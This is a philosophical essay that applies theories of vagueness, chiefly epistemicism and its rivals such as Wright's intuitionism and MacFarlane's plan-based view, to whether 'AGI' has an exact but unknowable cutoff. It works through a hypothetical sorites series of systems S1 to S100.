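# Epistemicism and the exact but unknowable cutoff for AGI

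## Why "AGI" is a vague word

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work. People disagree about how to define it and how close it is. In 2026, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner pointed to serious people who had said in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI was already here, and to others who thought it was at least a decade away.

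That disagreement is partly about machines and partly about the word "AGI". Like "bald", "tall" and "heap", "AGI" clearly applies to some things, clearly doesn't apply to others, and has borderline cases where nobody can say whether it applies. Philosophers have argued about such words since the fourth century BC. According to epistemicism, one of their theories, a vague word has an exact cutoff that depends on how people use the word, but they cannot know where it is. If this is true of "AGI", then AGI arrives at an exact point that nobody could identify. Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen, the theory's main defenders, developed it for everyday words; the application to "AGI" is this report's own.

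### Borderline cases

A vague term is one that has borderline cases, where competent speakers cannot tell whether the term applies even when they know the other relevant facts. In *Vagueness*, Mahtani (2018) imagines that all the male undergraduates at one university have been measured. A student over 220 cm is tall and one under 150 cm is not, but a student of 177 cm is a borderline case, because people who know his exact height still do not know whether to call him tall.

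"AGI" has borderline cases too. A system might write software and legal briefs as well as most professionals do, but forget every client overnight and be unable to learn a new trade on the job. Many people who had read all its test results would still hesitate to say whether it was AGI.

In *Concepts without boundaries* (1990), Mark Sainsbury objected to the standard definition. He thought that precise words can also have borderline cases, and that a concept is vague because it has no boundary. But his definition would rule out epistemicism without argument, while the standard definition leaves open whether vague words have boundaries.

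A word's extension is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "AGI" is the set of AGI systems. Bivalence is the principle that every statement is either true or false. Both ideas seem hard to apply to vague words, because a thing is either in a set or not, and nobody knows where to put the borderline cases. J. Robert G. Williams, in a handbook chapter also called *Vagueness*, notes that people can specify the set without deciding who belongs in it. For example, they can say that the extension of "bald" is the set of bald people. That description is as vague as the word "bald", but it may still pick out a precise set.

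### Ignorance, ambiguity and generality

Being unsure what a machine can do is different from being unsure whether the word "AGI" applies to it. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. It is hard to see how more testing would have settled the disagreement.

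Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, draws a similar contrast. When asked whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", people are reluctant to say yes or no. Dorr thinks this isn't due to ignorance, since someone who knew all the relevant facts would be just as reluctant. But when asked whether intelligent life exists elsewhere in the galaxy, people hold back because they don't know.

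Epistemicists agree that people know the facts about the glass, but think they don't know where "pretty full" stops applying. Mahtani contrasts "tall" with a basketball team's minimum height. Suppose outsiders don't know whether the minimum is 183 cm or 184 cm. An outsider could then know every student's height and still not know who qualifies. Mahtani thinks "tall" seems quite unlike this, because there seems to be no rule to be ignorant of. An epistemicist would answer that "tall" is more like the team's rule than it seems, except that nobody chose the number and nobody can look it up.

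A word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning, and "AGI" has many. Toner calls the concept a "fuzzy cloud" and lists several definitions, including OpenAI's, about outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and one from the AI researcher François Chollet, about learning new skills efficiently. A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning she intends, but this does not remove vagueness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, Sorensen gives the example of "child", which can mean offspring of any age or immature offspring. Even if a speaker specifies "immature offspring", the word still has borderline cases.

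"AGI" is vague in the same way. Toner lists Google DeepMind's wording as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Aguilera Briones observes that a similar phrase leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. Answering those questions would reduce the doubt, but some systems would still be hard to classify unless there were an exact test with an exact pass mark. And a speaker who stipulates a pass mark is using "AGI" with a different meaning. As Sorensen says, nobody can make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it.

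He also says that people should react differently to learning that a word has another meaning and learning that a case is borderline. Someone who says that all bachelors are men has no reason to back down on learning that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal. Someone who says that Martha is a woman, and then learns that Martha is younger than she looks and a borderline case, should hedge the claim. So an engineer who calls a system AGI in her own sense has no reason to back down when she hears that Chollet uses the word in another sense, but she should hedge if she learns that the system is a borderline case in hers.

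The line between ambiguity and vagueness is somewhat blurry. In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible meanings are very close together, like "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" as meanings of "tall", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. The definitions on Toner's list probably fall in between. To isolate the vagueness, we can assume that everyone has settled on one of these definitions, no matter which.

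A general word covers many different things, as "AGI" might cover a chatbot, a robot and a large team of software agents, but being general doesn't make a word vague. "Prime number", for example, covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases.

### Relative and absolute borderline cases

Further inquiry can settle some doubts about whether a word applies. Sorensen imagines a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She calculates his body mass index, where a value above 30 would count as obese. The index also leaves some cases doubtful, so she might then try a weight-for-height chart, which doesn't account for large bones or the ratio of fat to muscle. So far the boy is only a relative borderline case, meaning that a particular method fails to settle the question but a better one might. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry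 could settle it.

Many doubtful AI systems are presumably relative borderline cases at first. An evaluator who has seen an hour's demonstration can't say whether a system is AGI, but she might be able to after watching it do varied work for a month. If evaluators had run every test they could think of, studied the system's internals and watched it do a hundred different jobs, and still couldn't say, they would start to suspect that the difficulty lay with the concept rather than their methods.

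Sorensen thinks that only absolute borderline cases make a word vague, which is a more extreme view than Williamson's. Weatherson (2003), in *Review of "Vagueness and Contradiction"*, explains the difference with the word "noonish". On Williamson's view, people can't know whether 932 seconds after noon is still noonish because their powers of discrimination are limited, so a more discerning observer, perhaps God, could know. On Sorensen's view, not even God could know.

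### The series S1 to S100

Now imagine 100 AI systems, S1 to S100. S1 is plainly not AGI. S100 plainly is: it does every kind of intellectual work as well as the best people in the field. Each system is slightly more capable than the one before it, on a single scale. (Anyone who finds a hundred steps too coarse can use a million. The argument is the same.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for a series of this kind. The items must be ordered along a dimension that determines whether the word applies, neighbours must differ only slightly, and the word must apply at one end and not at the other. S1 to S100 meet these conditions by stipulation.

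Égré mentions that the word "intelligent" leaves open which qualities matter and how to combine them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses the objection that AI's uneven abilities leave no single dimension to track. A system that beats people in 80 percent of domains might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20 percent.

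We can mostly avoid this problem by also stipulating that each system does everything at least as well as its predecessor and something slightly better. We can then agree that S51 is more capable than S50 without weighing chess against contract law. But the series is only one of many ways that abilities could improve, and another might reach AGI after a different number of steps.

### The sorites argument

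The argument has two premises:

1. S1 is not AGI.
2. For any number n from 1 to 99, if Sn is not AGI, then Sn+1 is not AGI either.

Premise 2 is the tolerance principle for "AGI", the claim that a tiny difference never changes whether the word applies. It is very plausible. If S42 differs from S41 only by getting one more question right on a tax law exam, it would be strange to say that S42 is AGI but S41 is not.

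Take n = 1. If S1 is not AGI, then S2 is not AGI. S1 is not AGI, so S2 is not AGI. The same step with n = 2 shows that S3 is not AGI. After 99 steps, it follows that S100 is not AGI, which is false. The argument also works in reverse. If we start with S100 and remove a little ability at a time, it follows that S1 is AGI.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap, and they usually credit the original version to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. An argument that moves by tiny steps, each seemingly harmless, from a clear case to an absurd conclusion must go wrong somewhere. Premise 1 is plainly true. Each step uses only the rule that "P" and "if P then Q" together give "Q", and few people want to abandon that. So the natural suspect is the tolerance principle. But if it is false, then in standard logic the following is true:

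There is some n such that Sn is not AGI and Sn+1 is AGI.

That looks like a cutoff. Sorensen reached the same conclusion about a pile of sand, and reacted with "Ouch!", in a passage from his *Vagueness and Contradiction* (2001) quoted in JC Beall's review of the book.

Going through the pairs one at a time doesn't help. Someone might deny that the cutoff falls between S1 and S2, then deny that it falls between S2 and S3, and so on up to S99 and S100. Williams uses a line of balding men to show that, in standard logic, these denials together amount to the tolerance principle. Anyone who accepts that S1 is not AGI and makes all 99 denials has to conclude that S100 is not AGI either.

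However, Watson (2026) points out in *Vagueness* that denying tolerance shows only that some pair of close neighbours differ, not that a single threshold separates all the non-cases from all the cases. The argument leaves open the possibility that S60 is AGI, S61 is not, and S62 is again. Watson, an unusual kind of epistemicist, thinks the borderline region of a vague word really is scattered in this way. That is harder to believe of S1 to S100, where no system is worse than its predecessor at anything. If extra ability never stops a system from being AGI, the series has exactly one cutoff.

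### What epistemicists claim

Epistemicists accept this result. For "AGI", their view comes in two parts:

- There is a cutoff. Some system in the series is AGI although the one just before it is not.
- Speakers cannot know which system that is.

Suppose the cutoff falls between S62 and S63. Then "S62 is AGI" is false, "S63 is AGI" is true, and the sorites argument fails at exactly one of its 99 steps. A person who guessed the right step would still not know it was right. Williamson (1997) makes the general claim in *Précis of "Vagueness"* that a sentence containing a vague word is either true or false even in a borderline case, but people cannot find out which.

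The claim that AGI has an exact cutoff and the claim that nobody can know where it is need separate arguments, since someone might in principle be able to find an exact cutoff. Together the claims are very hard to believe, as Sorensen admits, and not knowing where the cutoff is does not explain why. Williams draws a comparison with a lottery, where nobody knows in advance which ticket will win but everyone is comfortable with the thought that one of them will. Hardly anyone feels that way about the idea that one tiny improvement turns a system into AGI.

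The best-known rival theories are meant to avoid a hidden cutoff. Truth-value gap theorists say that "S60 is AGI" is neither true nor false if S60 is a borderline case. Supervaluationists count a statement as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making "AGI" precise, so they hold that it is true that the series has a cutoff somewhere, but that no statement placing the cutoff at a particular system is true. Degree theorists say that "Sn is AGI" gradually becomes more true as n rises, from completely false to completely true. Contextualists say that which systems "AGI" applies to changes with the conversation, and typically that the line never falls between the two systems a speaker is comparing.

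Most of these theories require some change to classical logic, the standard logic of textbooks, or to the usual account of truth that goes with it. Beall thinks the real disagreement is over whether to accept such changes. He writes that everybody agrees epistemicism is the best response to vagueness if classical logic must be kept, but that most philosophers find epistemicism incredible because few of them think classical logic must be kept.

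## Arguments that an exact cutoff exists

The most direct argument for a cutoff has three premises:

1. S1 is not AGI.
2. S100 is AGI.
3. Each system from S1 to S100 either is AGI or is not AGI.

By premise 2, S100 is AGI, so the series has a first system that is AGI. By premise 1, that system isn't S1, so another system comes immediately before it. This earlier system is not AGI, because it comes before the first one that is. So a system that is not AGI comes immediately before one that is.

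Premise 3 comes from the law of excluded middle, the principle of classical logic that for any statement P, either P or not P. Without it, you might reach a system and be unable to justify saying either that it is AGI or that it isn't, and the step-by-step argument through the series would fail.

The argument doesn't require every system after the first AGI to be AGI too. Suppose no system up to S60 is AGI, S61 is, S62 is not, and every system from S63 on is. The series then switches three times, but S61 is still the first AGI. The number of switches is always odd, because the series begins with a system that isn't AGI and ends with one that is.

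### Continuous growth

If ability grows continuously, no system comes immediately after another, so the cutoff cannot fall between two neighbouring systems. Suppose that ability can take any value from 0 to 100, and that a system at 0 is not AGI and a system at 100 is. A basic property of the real numbers guarantees that there is a highest level with no AGI below it. Say this level is 62.5. If more ability never stops a system from being AGI, every system above 62.5 is AGI and every system below it is not.

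A system exactly at the cutoff of 62.5 could either be AGI or fall short, and the cutoff is equally exact in both cases. If the system is AGI, it is the least capable AGI, and there is no most capable system that falls short. If it falls short, it is the most capable system that does, and there is no least capable AGI. Similarly, a system that improves smoothly over an afternoon has either a first moment at which it is AGI or a last moment at which it isn't, but not both.

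Sorensen has a separate argument about gradual processes, which Wright (1994) sets out and rejects in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*. Sorensen imagines two identical things that grow from short to tall at the same rate, one starting slightly before the other. Similarly, two laboratories could begin identical AGI training runs one second apart. It seems obvious that the earlier run will reach AGI first. So at some moment one system is AGI and the other is not, although only a second of training separates them. The gap could be arbitrarily small, so "AGI" must have an exact threshold.

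Wright thinks an earlier start means an earlier finish only when the word that marks the end of the process is no vaguer than the word that marks the start. "Is AGI" is vaguer than "has begun training", which is nearly precise. An epistemicist will say that this restriction presupposes that vague words have no exact boundaries. That seems fair, but the argument Wright disputes also presupposes that reaching AGI is the kind of event that has an exact time, so it will mostly persuade people who already think so.

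### Wright's objection to excluded middle

Someone who wants to avoid the cutoff in S1 to S100 can hardly deny premise 1 or premise 2, which leaves premise 3. Wright (2019), in *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox*, declines to accept it for vague words. He borrows the idea from intuitionists in mathematics, who think that a mathematical statement is true only if a proof is possible, and so don't assume that every unsettled statement is true or false. Wright similarly doesn't assume that vague words have the exact extensions epistemicists believe in. He suggests that belief in them may be mere superstition, supported only by its convenience for solving the sorites paradox.

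Wright agrees that the sorites argument disproves the tolerance principle. He also accepts that "there is no cutoff" leads to a contradiction, and therefore that it is not the case that there is no cutoff. In classical logic the two negations cancel, so there is a cutoff. Intuitionistic logic has no general rule for cancelling double negations, so Wright need not conclude that a cutoff exists.

He also points out that in a series where ability only increases, the existence of a cutoff is equivalent to excluded middle for the systems in the series. If there is a cutoff, every system before it is not AGI and every system after it is, so each system is one or the other. Conversely, if each system is one or the other, there is a cutoff, by the argument above. So given the two ends of the series, anyone who accepts premise 3 for S1 to S100 has already accepted a cutoff.

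Wright's best-known argument for doubting excluded middle for vague words in particular is about words like "yellow". If a patch is yellow, someone who looks at it in good light can tell that it is, and if it isn't yellow, she can tell that too. So if every patch either is yellow or isn't, someone could settle the question for every patch. Nobody has any guarantee of that, so nobody is entitled to assume that every patch either is yellow or isn't.

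This argument is less convincing for "AGI". Wright is discussing words that people apply by casual observation, whereas evaluators have to infer from tests whether a machine matches people across intellectual work, and the tests may miss some of its abilities. Even for "yellow", Wright concedes that the argument is unsafe, because its claim that people can always recognise a colour conflicts with Williamson's account of knowledge and with the common view that nobody can know the answer in a borderline case. He remains neutral about the claim, which leaves the argument inconclusive. He then looks for another way to support the same logic, using an account of when people know vague statements rather than when the statements are true.

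Wright agrees with the epistemicists that hesitation over borderline cases is no evidence against an exact cutoff. He imagines 100 soldiers lined up by height, from 6 ft 6 in down to 5 ft 6 in, and a judge who must say by eye whether each is at least 5 ft 10 in. The judge will confidently say yes at one end and no at the other, and will hesitate and contradict herself in between. People behave the same way with vague words, yet there is certainly an exact cutoff among the soldiers. Hesitation over S60 is therefore not evidence for or against a cutoff for "AGI". The soldiers differ from the AGI case in that their heights can be measured.

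### What classical logic is worth

Williamson thinks keeping classical logic is reason enough to accept hidden cutoffs. Wright quotes him calling classical logic and semantics "vastly superior to the alternatives in simplicity, power, past success" and in their fit with theories in other fields.

One can reply that classical logic's success comes from clear cases. An accountant can use it to work out who owes tax when it's clear who counts as a "resident", and avoid using it when it isn't. She doesn't need every borderline case to have a hidden answer. This is harder with S1 to S100, because the reasoning runs through clear and borderline cases together, and nobody can say exactly where the clear ones end.

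Epistemicism may also make classical logic less useful. Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'the Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*, mention that in Williamson's theory the exact meaning of a word may shift slightly without anyone noticing. For all anyone knows, "AGI" could mean one thing in the premises of an argument and something slightly different in the conclusion, which would make a valid-looking argument invalid. They conclude that every theory of vagueness brings complications, and that the choice depends on the details. This seems right. The argument from classical logic has some force, but its strength depends on how the theories' complications compare, and it falls well short of proving that no other logic will do.

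### Williamson's argument for bivalence

Williamson also has an argument that would make the comparison of costs unnecessary. If it works, anyone who says that a borderline statement is neither true nor false contradicts herself. It uses two principles about utterances, meaning particular uses of a sentence. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, writes them like this:

- (T) If an utterance says that P, it is true if and only if P.
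- (F) If an utterance says that P, it is false if and only if not P.

Suppose an engineer says "S60 is AGI", and suppose that her utterance is a counterexample to bivalence. The contradiction then takes four steps:

1. Her utterance is not true and not false. (This is the supposition.)
2. By (T), it is true if and only if S60 is AGI. It is not true, so S60 is not AGI.
3. By (F), it is false if and only if S60 is not AGI. It is not false, so it is not the case that S60 is not AGI.
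4. So S60 is not AGI, and it is not the case that S60 is not AGI.

Step 4 has the form "not P, and not not P". As Pelletier and Stainton point out, that is a contradiction even in intuitionistic logic, so Wright cannot avoid it by refusing to cancel the double negation. But the argument shows only that no utterance is a counterexample to bivalence. Concluding that every such utterance is true or false again requires classical logic. By excluded middle, S60 is AGI or it isn't, so by (T) and (F) the engineer's utterance is true or false. The same holds for every system, and since "S1 is AGI" is false and "S100 is AGI" is true, the cutoff follows.

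Dorr doubts that the truth of utterances is relevant, and gives a shorter argument that doesn't mention truth. Applied to the series, the argument is that either S60 is AGI or it isn't, nobody knows that it is, and nobody knows that it isn't, so there is something that nobody knows. Someone could object by giving up excluded middle, or by denying that nobody knows whether S60 is AGI. Dorr remarks that Williamson doesn't consider the second objection.

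### Objections to the truth principles

A theorist who thinks that "S60 is AGI" has no truth value will want to say that "It is true that S60 is AGI" is false. The two sentences then have different statuses, so she can't take (T) to mean that its two sides always match. Wright suggests that she accept (T) in a weaker sense, in which one side is true whenever the other is, but they may otherwise differ. In that sense, "her utterance is not true" doesn't imply "S60 is not AGI" if the second "not" means that "S60 is AGI" is false. If "not" means only "it is not true that", step 4 is harmless, because a sentence and its negation can both fail to be true.

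Pelletier and Stainton make much the same point with a third truth value, "indeterminate", and two kinds of negation.

| "S60 is AGI" | "It is true that S60 is AGI" | Exclusion negation | Choice negation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | true | false | false |
| indeterminate | false | true | indeterminate |
| false | false | true | true |

Exclusion negation makes a true sentence out of any sentence that isn't true. If "S60 is AGI" is indeterminate, its exclusion negation is true, so either the sentence or its negation is always true, and the supposition that starts Pelletier and Stainton's version of the argument never holds. Choice negation leaves an indeterminate sentence indeterminate, but then (T) fails for that sentence, because one side is indeterminate and the other is false. Pelletier and Stainton conclude that Williamson's principles presuppose bivalence, so anyone who rejects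 bivalence has no reason to accept them.

Williamson answers that the principles only spell out what truth is. If the engineer says that S60 is AGI, the statement is true if S60 is AGI and false if it isn't, and Williamson asks what else could be required. The challenge has force, since anyone willing to say "S60 is AGI" is willing to say "It's true that S60 is AGI". Wright admits that the two seem to express the same thought, but he sees no contradiction in denying that they do. So anyone who accepts truth-value gaps has to deny something plausible, but Williamson hasn't shown that such gaps are incoherent.

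There is a deeper reason to suspect that the argument is circular. Pelletier and Stainton suspect that S60 seems able to fail to be AGI only by lacking some property because Williamson already pictures a world in which each thing either has or lacks the property that a word stands for. If "AGI" stands for such a property, it has an exact extension from the start, and the argument about truth adds nothing. Williamson's defence is that someone who uses a word that stands for no such property says nothing, and that most speech would then be noise. But people might communicate well enough with rough methods for applying a word, which work well in most cases and leave the rest to their discretion. Such methods wouldn't sort every possible machine into AGI or not AGI.

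The principles also apply only to utterances that say something. Marques (2003), in *Bivalence and the Challenge of Truth-value Gaps*, takes Williamson's argument to show that a problematic utterance either says nothing or can't lack a truth value. Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, choose a version of the first option. They hold that vague words generally don't have unique meanings, and that sentences containing them are hardly ever true or false, even in clear cases. On this view, "A pocket calculator is not AGI" isn't true. Few people will want to accept that, but those who do can avoid the cutoff.

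### Leaving a question open

Wright thinks opponents of bivalence are mistaken to say that borderline statements are neither true nor false. Suppose two competent evaluators study S60, and one judges that it barely qualifies as AGI while the other judges that it just misses. People normally regard both opinions as permissible, but both would be wrong if "S60 is AGI" were neither true nor false. Wright therefore takes a borderline case to be one where nothing has settled the question, which is compatible with either answer. He never asserts that the engineer's utterance is neither true nor false, so Williamson has no such claim from which to derive a contradiction.

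In his reply to Wright, *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness* (1996), Williamson holds that statements made with vague words are true or false, and that understanding a statement does not reveal which it is. An epistemicist can use this to explain the disagreement between the two evaluators. One of them is wrong, but neither deserves criticism, because neither has been careless or misunderstood the word.

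Wright also proposes an account of what makes a question settled. On this account, S100 is *definitely* AGI because anyone who examined it and judged otherwise must have made a mistake that would lead others to distrust her judgement, such as misreading the logs or misunderstanding the word. People can disagree about S60 without any such mistake. Wright can then say that the boundary isn't sharp in the sense that no system that is definitely not AGI comes immediately before one that definitely is, which doesn't generate a sorites paradox. But he accepts that epistemicists could agree with all of this and add that the claim that S60 is AGI has a truth value. So his account of borderline cases doesn't refute theirs, although it removes one reason for believing it.

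Wright's most persuasive examples involve questions that people leave open on purpose. Williamson imagines a new word, "dommal", with two rules: all dogs are dommals, and nothing that isn't a mammal is one. The rules don't settle whether a cat is a dommal, but Williamson is content to say that it isn't. Wright compares this to a hiring committee that decides to interview Jones, decides not to interview anyone without a PhD, and then adjourns. It would be odd to conclude that Dr Smith, whom nobody has discussed, won't get an interview.

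A contract could treat "AGI" in the same way, stipulating that any system at least as capable as S80 counts as AGI, that nothing below S40 does, and that the rest will be negotiated later. Soames (2023), in *The Possibility of Partial Definition*, thinks all vague words are like this. Some rules are sufficient for applying them, others are sufficient for withholding them, and in the remaining cases the rules justify neither. Someone who agrees with Soames can decline to say either that S60 is AGI or that it isn't, without asserting that "S60 is AGI" is neither true nor false. An epistemicist has to say that the contract settles the status of S60 even though the parties deliberately left it open, and (T) and (F) are weak support for that claim.

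### Hidden boundaries in rival theories

Most people who object to epistemicism do so because they can't believe in a boundary that nobody can find. MacFarlane (2019) observes in *How to Resist Epistemicism* that many rival theories have such boundaries too.

A theory with truth-value gaps might hold that "Sn is AGI" is false up to S54, neither true nor false from S55 to S70, and true from S71. This replaces one unknowable boundary with two, one between S54 and S55 and another between S70 and S71. A theory with degrees of truth has the same problem, because there is still a last system for which "Sn is AGI" is completely false and a first for which it is completely true, and nobody knows which they are. Gap and degree theorists therefore need to explain why people can't find these boundaries. MacFarlane says that once they have an explanation, they might as well accept bivalence. He credits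 the core of this argument to Williamson and thinks it persuaded many philosophers to take epistemicism seriously.

Someone who divides the series into true, false, and neither might deny that the "neither" cases begin at an exact point, because "neither true nor false" is itself vague. But then the three-way division doesn't describe the series accurately, and she needs to say what would. Wright raises a similar problem for the idea that the rules of language require a verdict in clear cases and only permit one in borderline cases. Either there is a sharp line between what the rules require and what they only permit, which nobody can locate, or there are further borderline cases between the two, and the same question arises about those.

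MacFarlane's observation is a good reply to someone who rejects epistemicism for having a hidden boundary and then adopts a theory that has two. But it gives no reason to think that hidden boundaries exist, and MacFarlane thinks they don't.

### MacFarlane's case against all hidden boundaries

MacFarlane's argument starts from the premise that when people assert something, they intend their listeners to know what they are asserting. Listeners who didn't know this couldn't add the assertion to the assumptions that everyone in the conversation shares.

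This doesn't yet rule out a hidden cutoff. A person can say that the Willis Tower is taller than the Empire State Building without knowing the height of either. In the same way, "George is tall" could mean that George's height is above the threshold for "tall", and listeners would understand it without knowing the threshold.

MacFarlane objects that speakers keep changing how they use such words. He imagines eleven apples on a table, ranging from 92 mm to 52 mm across. Someone can ask for "the large apple", treating only the biggest as large, or for "a few of the large apples", treating several as large. Both uses are correct, and listeners usually accept either. So if there is a threshold, it must depend on what the speaker has in mind on that occasion. But speakers hardly ever have an exact threshold in mind. Someone might intend to count men over 195 cm as tall and men under 185 cm as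 not tall, without having decided anything about a man of 192 cm.

An epistemicist could say that listeners think of the cutoff simply as "the threshold in this context". MacFarlane replies that this isn't enough for understanding. If someone says "That's a nice one" and gives no clue what she is pointing at, nobody understands her by thinking "she means the thing she means". He concludes that the context has no threshold, not even a hidden one. His argument applies equally to theories that use truth-value gaps or degrees of truth, which would require speakers to coordinate on even more.

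He also cites the way people talk. With a borderline apple, it is natural to say "We could count this one as large" and odd to say "This one is probably large". If the question is whether the apple is as large as a baseball across the room, "probably" sounds natural and "we could count" sounds odd. People treat the comparison with the baseball as something to find out, but they treat whether the borderline apple is large as something to decide.

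In MacFarlane's alternative, people in a conversation share a mixture of beliefs about the world and plans for using words. Suppose some engineers have agreed to count S65 as AGI and S55 as not AGI, and a new system appears at a level somewhere around S64 to S66. When one of them says "This is AGI too", she rules out certain combinations, such as the new system being at S64 while the line is at S65. She is not just claiming that the system is at least as good as S65, or just lowering the standard. Each complete plan for using "AGI" draws a line somewhere, but the engineers have no complete plan, so there is no fact about where their line is.

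This also weakens the link between bivalence and hidden cutoffs. MacFarlane can accept classical logic, and even that everything people say is either true or false, as long as "true" and "false" depend on plans the way "AGI" does. The engineers can agree that "S60 is AGI" is true or false even though there is no fact they are missing. If he is right, the arguments from classical logic and from (T) and (F) could be sound without showing that there is a hidden boundary in the epistemicist's sense.

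MacFarlane's objection to hidden cutoffs is probably weaker for "AGI" than for "large". He grants that a hidden threshold would be compatible with communication if it stayed the same from one conversation to the next. The threshold for "large" moves because speakers are free to move it. But when someone announces that AGI has arrived, others don't go along with it as they would with a request for the large apples. They argue as if one side were wrong, which suggests that speakers defer to a common standard, and that standard could have an unknown boundary. However, the arguments may be largely about which definition to use, and once people have settled on one, they may well say "I suppose we could count it" about a system like S60. MacFarlane's objection is still the most serious of the objections to hidden cutoffs, because it explains what people are doing in borderline cases without appealing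 to facts they can't know.

### Watson's scattered extension

Watson, in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, keeps bivalence but gives up the sharp border. He compares a vague word to wallpaper that fades from black on the left to white on the right, as if printed by an old dot-matrix printer. Every dot is black or white, but the two are mixed in the grey area, so there is no place where black stops and white begins. The dots could even be too small for any magnifying glass to reveal. In Watson's view, borderline cases are like the dots in the grey area, in that each has a definite status but they are mixed almost at random.

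Watson expects this because meaning depends on use, and people use vague words erratically in borderline cases. To show how use could settle each case, he imagines an ideal jury of competent speakers who know all the facts. A statement is false if the jurors agree that it is false, and true otherwise. The jurors will presumably not agree that "S60 is AGI" is false, or that "S60 is not AGI" is false, so this rule makes both statements true. Watson could avoid the contradiction by putting only unnegated statements to the jury, but he would need a reason for treating "AGI" and "not AGI" differently.

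Watson also suggests why the tolerance principle seems true. He thinks people imagine a machine getting "just a little bit" better, not getting one more exam question right, and that they find a generalisation obvious that allows exceptions, like "dogs bark". This generalisation is that systems slightly better than a system that isn't AGI are generally not AGI either. It can be true even though some of those systems are AGI, so it can't support a sorites argument. A traditional epistemicist could accept this explanation too, without accepting the scattering.

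If ability varies continuously, Watson's scattering still has a highest level with no AGI below it. Above that level, AGI and non-AGI may be thoroughly mixed, but the mixing begins at an exact point that nobody can find. Watson could avoid this only by extending the mixture to the bottom of the scale, so that some systems barely more capable than the least capable one are AGI. Both options are unattractive for someone who wanted to do without sharp borders.

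Even if Watson is right, there is a first AGI among the finite number of systems released so far, provided at least one of them is AGI. By bivalence, each system either is AGI or isn't, and one of those that are has the earliest release date (or several do, if they came out at the same moment). The density of possible abilities makes no difference, because the argument concerns only actual systems.

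But knowing which system was the first AGI would not establish whether later systems were AGI. The twelfth system on the list might be the first AGI, the thirteenth might not be AGI, and the fourteenth might be AGI again. This could happen with real releases, since a new model can be better at programming and worse at medicine than the model it replaces.

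## How usage could fix the cutoff

If "AGI" has an exact cutoff, something must explain why it falls where it does and not one system earlier or later. According to Williamson, the cutoff depends on how people use the word. Usage covers both how speakers actually apply or withhold a word and how they are disposed to, so it includes what an engineer would say about S60 if someone showed it to her, even if nobody ever does.

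### Meaning and use

Williamson holds that meaning supervenes on use, so there is no difference in meaning without a difference in use. If people in two countries applied "AGI" to the same systems, hesitated over the same ones and had exactly the same dispositions, the word would have the same cutoff in both countries, rather than S63 in one and S64 in the other.

On a broader version of this idea, two possible worlds that are alike in every other respect must also be alike in meaning. According to Gasparri's *Semantic Supervenience* (2021), most philosophers of language accept this version, often without argument. Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor have challenged it. Williamson also allows things besides usage to affect meaning. What "gold" means, for example, may depend partly on what the metal is really like.

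Supervenience doesn't imply that meanings are exact. Teller (2024), in *Williamson's Epistemicism and Properties Accounts of Predicates*, quotes the philosopher Rosanna Keefe's comparison with exam marking, where identical scripts should get the same mark but that requirement doesn't settle what the pass mark is. Teller complains that Williamson was asked why use should produce an exact boundary and instead answered a question about how meaning depends on use. The complaint is fair, but Williamson argues for exactness separately, from classical logic and bivalence. Supervenience only adds that the exact meaning depends on use, so this part of his theory is no stronger than those arguments.

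Williamson thinks there is no formula for getting from usage to the cutoff. In passages quoted in *The End of Vagueness* (Kerr and Scharp 2022), he denies that a vague word starts to apply where everyone agrees to apply it, or where a majority does. So even if 49 percent of competent speakers would call S57 AGI and 51 percent would call S58 AGI, the cutoff need not fall between them.

One reason is that many people make the same mistakes. Williamson points out that some people look thinner than they are, so most observers could be wrong about whether they are thin. Similarly, if a system writes fluently, most people might credit it with abilities it lacks and call it AGI. We could try counting only the verdicts that people would give if they had all the facts. Williamson replies that ordinary speakers couldn't cope with so much information, and that an ideal speaker who could cope might know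 the answer.

Williamson adds that his rivals have no formula for deriving meaning from use either, and that meaning may depend on use in an "unsurveyably chaotic" way. Teller wonders how anyone could then learn a language. But the chaos might affect only the boundary's exact position, while people learn the word from clear cases. Williamson thinks that understanding a word means participating fully in the practice of using it, which doesn't require knowing the boundary. So an engineer who gets the clear cases right and hesitates over S60 understands "AGI" as well as anyone.

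### Falsehood by default

Suppose half the competent speakers apply "AGI" to S60 and half do not, and neither half is better informed or more confident. Bivalence still requires "S60 is AGI" to be true or false, but it is hard to see how usage could make it either.

Williamson answers that truth and falsity are not symmetrical, because falsity is just the failure to be true. If usage doesn't do enough to make "S60 is AGI" true, the statement is therefore false, provided that it says something. In a passage that Teller quotes, Williamson sums this up as "Reference can go by default."

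Suppose usage supports withholding "AGI" from every system up to S54, is balanced from S55 to S70, and supports applying the term from S71 on. By the default rule, no system in the balanced stretch is AGI, so the cutoff falls between S70 and S71. In general, the rule puts the cutoff at the top of the balanced stretch, which makes AGI arrive late. If a laboratory announces that it has built AGI and usage is evenly split on its system, the announcement is false.

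This seems to make the cutoff too easy to find, since a survey that showed an even split on S60 would reveal that S60 is not AGI. An epistemicist has to say that an even split among speakers is not the same as a balance in usage. Some verdicts may count for more than others, and no formula gives their weights. So usage might favour one verdict on S60 even though a survey comes out at 50–50, and nobody can tell where the balanced stretch ends. (Whether much better data would help is a separate question.)

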